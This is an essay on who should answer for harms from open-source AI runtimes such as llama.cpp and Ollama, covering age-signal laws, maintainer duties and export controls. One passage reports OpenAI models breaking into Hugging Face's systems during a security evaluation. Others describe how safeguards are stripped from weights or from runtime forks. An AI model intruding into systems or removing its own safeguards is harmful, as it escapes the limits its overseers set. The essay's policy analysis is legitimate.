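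The open-source editor GIMP doesn't include banknote detection. Its developers couldn't publish the code for a secret detector without revealing how it works, and anyone could remove the detector from a fork. A determined counterfeiter can avoid the check in other editors by using GIMP. An opportunist with a home scanner might not bother to switch, especially as many photocopiers and printers also check for banknotes. Banknote detection also gets in the way of some designers and teachers who have a lawful reason to reproduce a note.

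Central banks design banknotes, so they can add a hidden pattern for software to detect. Inference runtimes can't copy this approach, because nobody can add such a pattern to a teenager's face and scam emails have no fixed design. The nearest equivalent for AI is a list of fingerprints of known abusive models, which also gives software something specific to detect.

The second example is a legal mandate, California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. When someone sets up an account on a new device, the operating system has to ask for the main user's age or birth date. It sorts the answer into one of four brackets (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adult) and sends the bracket to app stores and developers. Developers have to request the bracket when a user downloads and launches an app, and the law then treats them as knowing the user's age range. For each affected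 child, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

The law's original version applied to anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system. Tom's Hardware's *California introduces age verification law for all operating systems* points out that this included Linux, an open-source system that many groups publish in their own versions, or distributions. TechRadar's *Linux backlash leads to California law change on age verification* reports concern in the Linux community that the law would be hard to enforce where no company owns the system. ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026) describes the same problem, since age signals assume "an identifiable operator who can be held accountable".

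Legislators conceded before the law took effect, passing an amendment, AB 1856, by 39 votes to none in the Senate and 69 to none in the Assembly. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. In the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), the definition of an operating system provider excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, share and modify it.

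The wording may exempt more than Linux. Novaknown's *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) observes that the wording excludes the distributor, not just the open-source product, so Microsoft or Google, which also publish open-source software, might try to use the exemption. No court or attorney general had settled the question when the article appeared.

The exemption may also protect open-source applications less than it seems to. It appears only in the definition of an operating system provider, while the separate definition of "developer" has no exception for open-source licences. The law excludes software components that aren't offered to consumers as stand-alone programs, and this exclusion should apply to llama.cpp's core library. Ollama's desktop program could be covered by the law if an app store distributes it. The company would then have to request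 an age signal on a Windows computer, but an exempt version of Linux might not provide one.

An age bracket would give a local program information about the user that doesn't come from the prompt, which it has never had before. An image tool could prevent a 14-year-old from turning off its filter while letting an adult do so, which would be useful because many of the offenders are teenagers. But the law relies on what the account holder enters and doesn't require anyone to verify it.

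EFF, an American digital rights group, supported the open-source exemption but considers the underlying law unconstitutional because it would lead companies to block young people from lawful speech. In May, EFF also objected to a plan to extend the duty to browsers and websites, and legislators later dropped the plan. The objection about lawful speech would also apply to a runtime filter that kept a teenager from asking about contraception or sexual abuse. A maintainer who used the signal would therefore do better to apply it to sexual image generation than to text.

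## Who is best placed to prevent the harm?

Who is best placed to prevent a harm depends on the kind of harm. Maintainers can prevent accidental server exposure more easily than anyone else. Model hubs and companies that run models for other people can usually do more than maintainers to prevent deliberate image abuse. When somebody runs a model privately on a laptop, hardly anyone else can intervene. People who accept all this still disagree about what maintainers owe.

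### Four views of what maintainers owe

The most permissive view treats a runtime as a general-purpose tool whose maintainers owe the public only honest code, with no hidden functions and no false claims about what it does. The best argument for this view is consistency. The maintainers of Linux, and of the compilers that turn llama.cpp's code into a working program, also helped to produce the scam emails that people write with llama.cpp, and nobody holds them responsible. Anyone who wants to hold llama.cpp's maintainers responsible would have to explain why the same rule shouldn't apply to the maintainers of Linux and the compilers.

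The Free Software Foundation's freedom to run a program for any purpose comes close to this view, but it is a right for users and doesn't settle what maintainers owe anyone else. The deepfake developers who compared their software to a hammer also came close, but they refused to help people who seemed to be making sexual deepfakes. The view doesn't account well for defects, because a maintainer who ignores a reported memory flaw may have been honest.

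A more demanding view is that maintainers owe security, safe defaults and documentation but don't have to police use. The closest published version is *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), by the founder of Drupal, an open-source program for running websites. Buytaert argues that Drupal's developers are responsible for how they handle a private report of a security flaw, because they control that, but not for someone using Drupal to run a fraudulent site, because they don't. Buytaert doesn't discuss runtimes, but the same reasoning would make llama.cpp's maintainers responsible for fixing memory flaws and not for scam emails that people generate with the software.

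This principle is attractive because it makes people responsible only for their own decisions. But developers partly choose how much they control. Tornado Cash's founders gave up the power to alter or stop its pools, and a company could give up control in a similar way to avoid a duty. A company that collected its users' prompts would gain control that most users don't want it to have. The principle therefore has to cover control that maintainers could reasonably have built, such as a password on an open port, as well as the control they have now.

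Others would place duties on whoever earns money or hosts the model, and exempt volunteers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and Product Liability Directive largely work this way. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to stop abuse, because they can see new accounts, payments and query patterns. Its main example is a rival that copies a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers, but a fraudster using Ollama Cloud would leave similar traces.

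However, money and hosting don't always go together. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating the victim and preventing it. Money mainly helps with compensation, whereas hosting lets a company stop or prevent a harm. Hugging Face could afford to pay someone harmed by a llama.cpp user, but its money wouldn't have let it stop that user. Exempting volunteers also leaves a gap, because an unpaid publisher of popular model files can spread a defect as widely as a company can.

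The most demanding view is that safeguards belong in runtimes because few other places remain once the weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can recall released weights and that users can bypass the safeguards built into them. But every local copy needs a runtime, and many popular applications share llama.cpp's engine, so a safeguard there would reach many people at once.

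*Beyond the Binary* itself concludes instead that developers should release models only as openly as a risk assessment justifies. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the best reply to the objection that users would remove a safeguard. Governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws, and MacCarthy thinks the possibility of removal is likewise a poor reason to leave a safeguard out. But MacCarthy applies this to model developers, hubs and cloud companies, not to runtimes, so the case for putting the duty on runtimes relies on arguments made about other parties.

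### Who knows, and who can act?

The people who know about a risk are often not the ones with the power to prevent it. According to Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, developers know a model's limitations but not how people will use it. Companies that adapt the model choose the setting in which harm may occur, but often have less technical skill. Users know their own purpose best, but may not know about faults that others have already found. Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that coherent accountability requires knowledge and control at the same time.

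The table compares the main parties on both, and on two practical questions: whether a measure lasts, and what it costs lawful users.

| Party | Knowledge of the use | Power to stop it | Does the measure last? | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Knows the model's weaknesses, not its users | Can filter training data, test the model or withhold the weights | Longer than a removable filter | High if it withholds the weights |
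| Model hub | Sees files, descriptions and complaints, not prompts | Can remove a file | Until someone uploads a copy | Low for models made for abuse |
| Tool maintainer | Almost none | Can fix flaws and set defaults | Yes if it protects the user, rarely if it obstructs them | Low for a closed port, high for a filter on everything |
| Cloud host | Knows who pays, but may not see prompts | Can close an account | Until the customer moves elsewhere | Some loss of privacy, and some wrongly closed accounts |
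| Deployer | Can read prompts and knows what its product is for | Can filter, refuse or ban | As long as it runs the service | False alarms, though users can complain |
| User | Complete | Can choose not to do it | Only if the user wants it to | None |

Deployers are best placed overall to prevent harm. A company that runs a customer chatbot can read the prompts, judge them against the chatbot's purpose and block an abusive customer. But when someone runs a model on their own laptop, the deployer and the user are the same person, so no one else can provide this check. Tool maintainers know the least about how their tools are used, but they can change a default for everyone who installs the next version.

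*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of how far along the chain someone can see. llama.cpp's maintainers have a very near horizon. They know who contributes code, who reports bugs and which well-known products include the engine, but they don't know about an app whose developer never contacts them, let alone that app's users. The company behind Ollama can see much further through its cloud service than through its desktop program.

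Maintainers' limited view of downstream use is a good excuse for not knowing about a particular fraud, but a poor one for ignoring a risk that anybody could predict. Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses an AI system primarily responsible, and divide the remaining responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Runtime maintainers know little about any one exposed server, but they can do a great deal to prevent exposure in general.

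Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, grades responsibility by how specific someone's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The developer chooses how to weight the die, but not how any throw will land. Hilbert's five layers of responsibility run from the choice of a training goal to supervision after release, and none is for runtimes.

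The comparison with a weighted die still helps to distinguish the projects. Running a model with an engine like llama.cpp is like throwing a die that somebody else weighted. Compressing the model to 2 bits changes the weighting, perhaps without anyone checking how. Ollama's templates and default settings resemble the choices that Hilbert classes as deployment. On that reading, quantizers and packagers have more responsibility than engine maintainers for what a model writes. Hilbert also thinks that an adequate warning can shift responsibility towards deployers and users, which gives maintainers a self-interested reason to write one.

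Runtimes are missing from older guidance too. After the Partnership on AI's workshop in 2024, Srikumar and colleagues listed ten measures to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. They assigned these to model providers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application developers. For sexual images made without consent, model providers would screen their training data, and both they and the adapters would add content filters. Hosting services would moderate models tailored to such images, and application developers would add detection and a way to report abuse. Social media platforms could then limit the images' spread.

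Quantizers can reasonably be classed as adapters and Ollama's desktop program as an application, but a bare inference engine doesn't fit any of the categories. Its maintainers could still help with several of the 15 measures, including guidance for developers, a channel for reporting incidents, and support for watermarks and signed files.

It is also hard to tell how much of the industry depends on runtimes. Cen and colleagues traced links between about 9,700 companies and other organisations, using more than 13,000 public documents. They see resources and control as concentrated at the top of the supply chain, among those with computing power, data and skilled staff, while use and risk expand rapidly at the bottom. This is a reason to place duties on large suppliers, which can set terms for everyone below them.

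But Cen and colleagues began their search with 36 model providers. The list includes Hugging Face, llama.cpp's parent company, but no dedicated runtime project. Their sources are mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, and programmers rarely issue a press release when they copy llama.cpp into an app. The map therefore probably understates how many products a fault in llama.cpp would affect.

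### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) sets out an economic method for deciding who should bear a loss that several people could have prevented. The law should generally place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have avoided it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. If bargaining were free, the choice would matter less, because everyone else could pay the right party to act. But the future victims of a scam can't find one another, so they can't negotiate together with the maintainers of a tool like Ollama.

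Take an exposed Ollama server. Suppose the maintainers would need 200 hours to build, test and support a Redis-style check on outside connections. Suppose also that each owner would need two hours to put a password-protected proxy in front of the server. (Both figures are guesses.) For the roughly 23,000 hosts that SentinelOne saw persistently, the owners would spend

$$23{,}000 \times 2 = 46{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

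or 230 times as long as the maintainers. Even if nine owners in ten had opened their servers on purpose, the others would need 4,600 hours, which is 23 times as long. Owners also have to learn that the danger exists before they can do anything about it, and the maintainers already know.

Unlike the maintainers, the owner knows whether the server is supposed to be public. The arrangement that takes the least effort is therefore for the maintainers to supply a safe default and the owner to decide whether to override it. A cloud company could also block Ollama's usual port on rented machines until a customer asks to open it, but that wouldn't protect a computer in somebody's home.

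Deliberate image abuse is a harder case. Read literally, the test makes the abuser best placed to prevent the harm, because not making the picture takes no effort, and criminal law rightly starts with the abuser. But some abusers expect to get away with it, so we should also ask who else could easily prevent the harm. The person in the picture is the worst candidate. She could take every photograph of herself off the internet, but that would be a heavy burden on someone who had done nothing wrong, and a classmate could still use a school photograph.

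The hub hosting a model trained to make sexual images of a particular person can probably prevent the harm with the least burden. A moderator can often check a complaint in minutes, and removing the file affects hardly any lawful users. The operator of a hosted image service can do even more, because it can check each picture before the customer sees it. A filter in a general-purpose runtime imposes a much greater burden for each abusive image it stops, because it checks everyone's pictures and determined abusers can remove it.

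A nudity check interferes with fewer lawful uses in FaceFusion than in a general image program. Once the software is on someone's computer, FaceFusion's maintainers may be able to prevent casual misuse more easily than anyone else.

Calabresi's method compares costs but doesn't determine who deserves to bear them. A volunteer might be able to prevent a loss more cheaply than anyone else and still reasonably object to working unpaid to protect a company's servers. Calabresi treated justice as a separate limit on reducing costs.

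### Could governments restrict the weights instead?

In the second half of 2026, American politicians and companies argued about a control much earlier in the chain. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model close in capability to the best American ones, and released the weights eleven days later. American officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from an Anthropic model and threatened sanctions. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), by September the administration was reportedly also considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

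More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter on Microsoft's website defending open weights (Microsoft, 2026). They warn against depending on a few closed providers and ask for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". The signatories include Nvidia, which has an interest in the outcome because it sells chips to people who run open models.

Anthropic, whose closed models compete with open ones, also opposes blanket bans on open-weight models. *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban. Amodei wants export controls on chips, action against large-scale copying, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. In December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models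 (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Writers for *Lawfare*, a site about law and national security, have considered where restrictions might work. Sharma thinks a ban on downloading may not be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has passed works through the government's own purchasing, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems. The domestic options Sharma considers workable are purchasing rules of this kind and inspections that treat open and closed models alike. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants any licensing system to include free-speech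 protections, whether or not weights count as speech.

MacCarthy is more hopeful about banning models that fail a safety review, because even bad actors would need to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach these businesses. That seems too optimistic, because people can also pass copies directly to one another. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach hosts abroad, and so wants cooperation with China.

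Neither Sharma's nor MacCarthy's proposal would restrict runtimes, and the legal obstacles to restricting weights would probably apply to runtimes too. Stout notes that American export rules generally don't cover freely published software, and llama.cpp's public code fits that description at least as well as a file of weights does. Maintainers do have one crude option, which is to leave out the code that a new family of models needs. But someone else could add that code in a fork, and a runtime that can't load an abusive version of a model usually can't load the harmless original either.

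Restrictions also hinder defenders. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Its staff then ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A compulsory filter in the runtime could have blocked that analysis too.

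### What would change the answer?

Much of the disagreement comes down to facts that nobody seems to have measured well. Consider a filter that a runtime turns on by default. The share of harmful attempts it prevents is roughly

$$k \times c \times (1 - r)$$

where $k$ is the share of attempts by people who leave the filter on, $c$ is the share of those attempts that it catches, and $r$ is the share of blocked people who then succeed with another program. Suppose half leave it on, it catches 90 per cent, and a fifth of the people it blocks switch. It then prevents 36 per cent of the attempts. If only a tenth leave it on and four fifths of the people it blocks switch, it prevents 1.8 per cent. (These figures are invented.) Two people could share the same ethical principles and still disagree about the filter, because one expects it to prevent a third of the harm and the other expects it to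 prevent almost none.

llama.cpp is hard to replace because, although anyone can copy its code in minutes, a copy stays useful only if someone keeps adding code for new models and hardware. But a filter inside llama.cpp is easy to remove, since anyone can keep taking the original project's updates and delete the filter each time. This strengthens the case for giving maintainers duties about security, because users have no reason to remove a security fix, and weakens the case for making maintainers police use.

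Most people probably keep a default that protects them, since SentinelOne found few of Ollama's users exposed. There seems to be no comparable figure for how many people who want to make an abusive image keep a filter that blocks it. A project could roughly estimate this by comparing downloads of its standard version with downloads of forks that remove the filter.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Uren. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may therefore appear in a downloadable model within months, and MacCarthy notes that removing a model's safeguards can take only minutes.

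Safeguards in runtimes may be justified for fraud or hacking by amateurs, because a more capable model makes each amateur more dangerous and a default filter would stop some of them. But a filter would not stop a person determined to start an epidemic, who would remove it, and one such person could be enough. The worse the possible harm, the more its prevention depends on the developer's decision whether to release the weights.

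Buytaert would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model makes mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move the download to another country. In July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made such harm that much easier, but expected that one eventually would.

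For now, the size of the most capable open models gives cloud hosts some control. Few people own the hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of processors needed to run one, so most users have to rent machines or pay for a hosted service, and the provider can close their accounts. Quantization and better small models weaken this control. If a model that can break into a company's network fits on a laptop, an attacker can run it without a cloud host.
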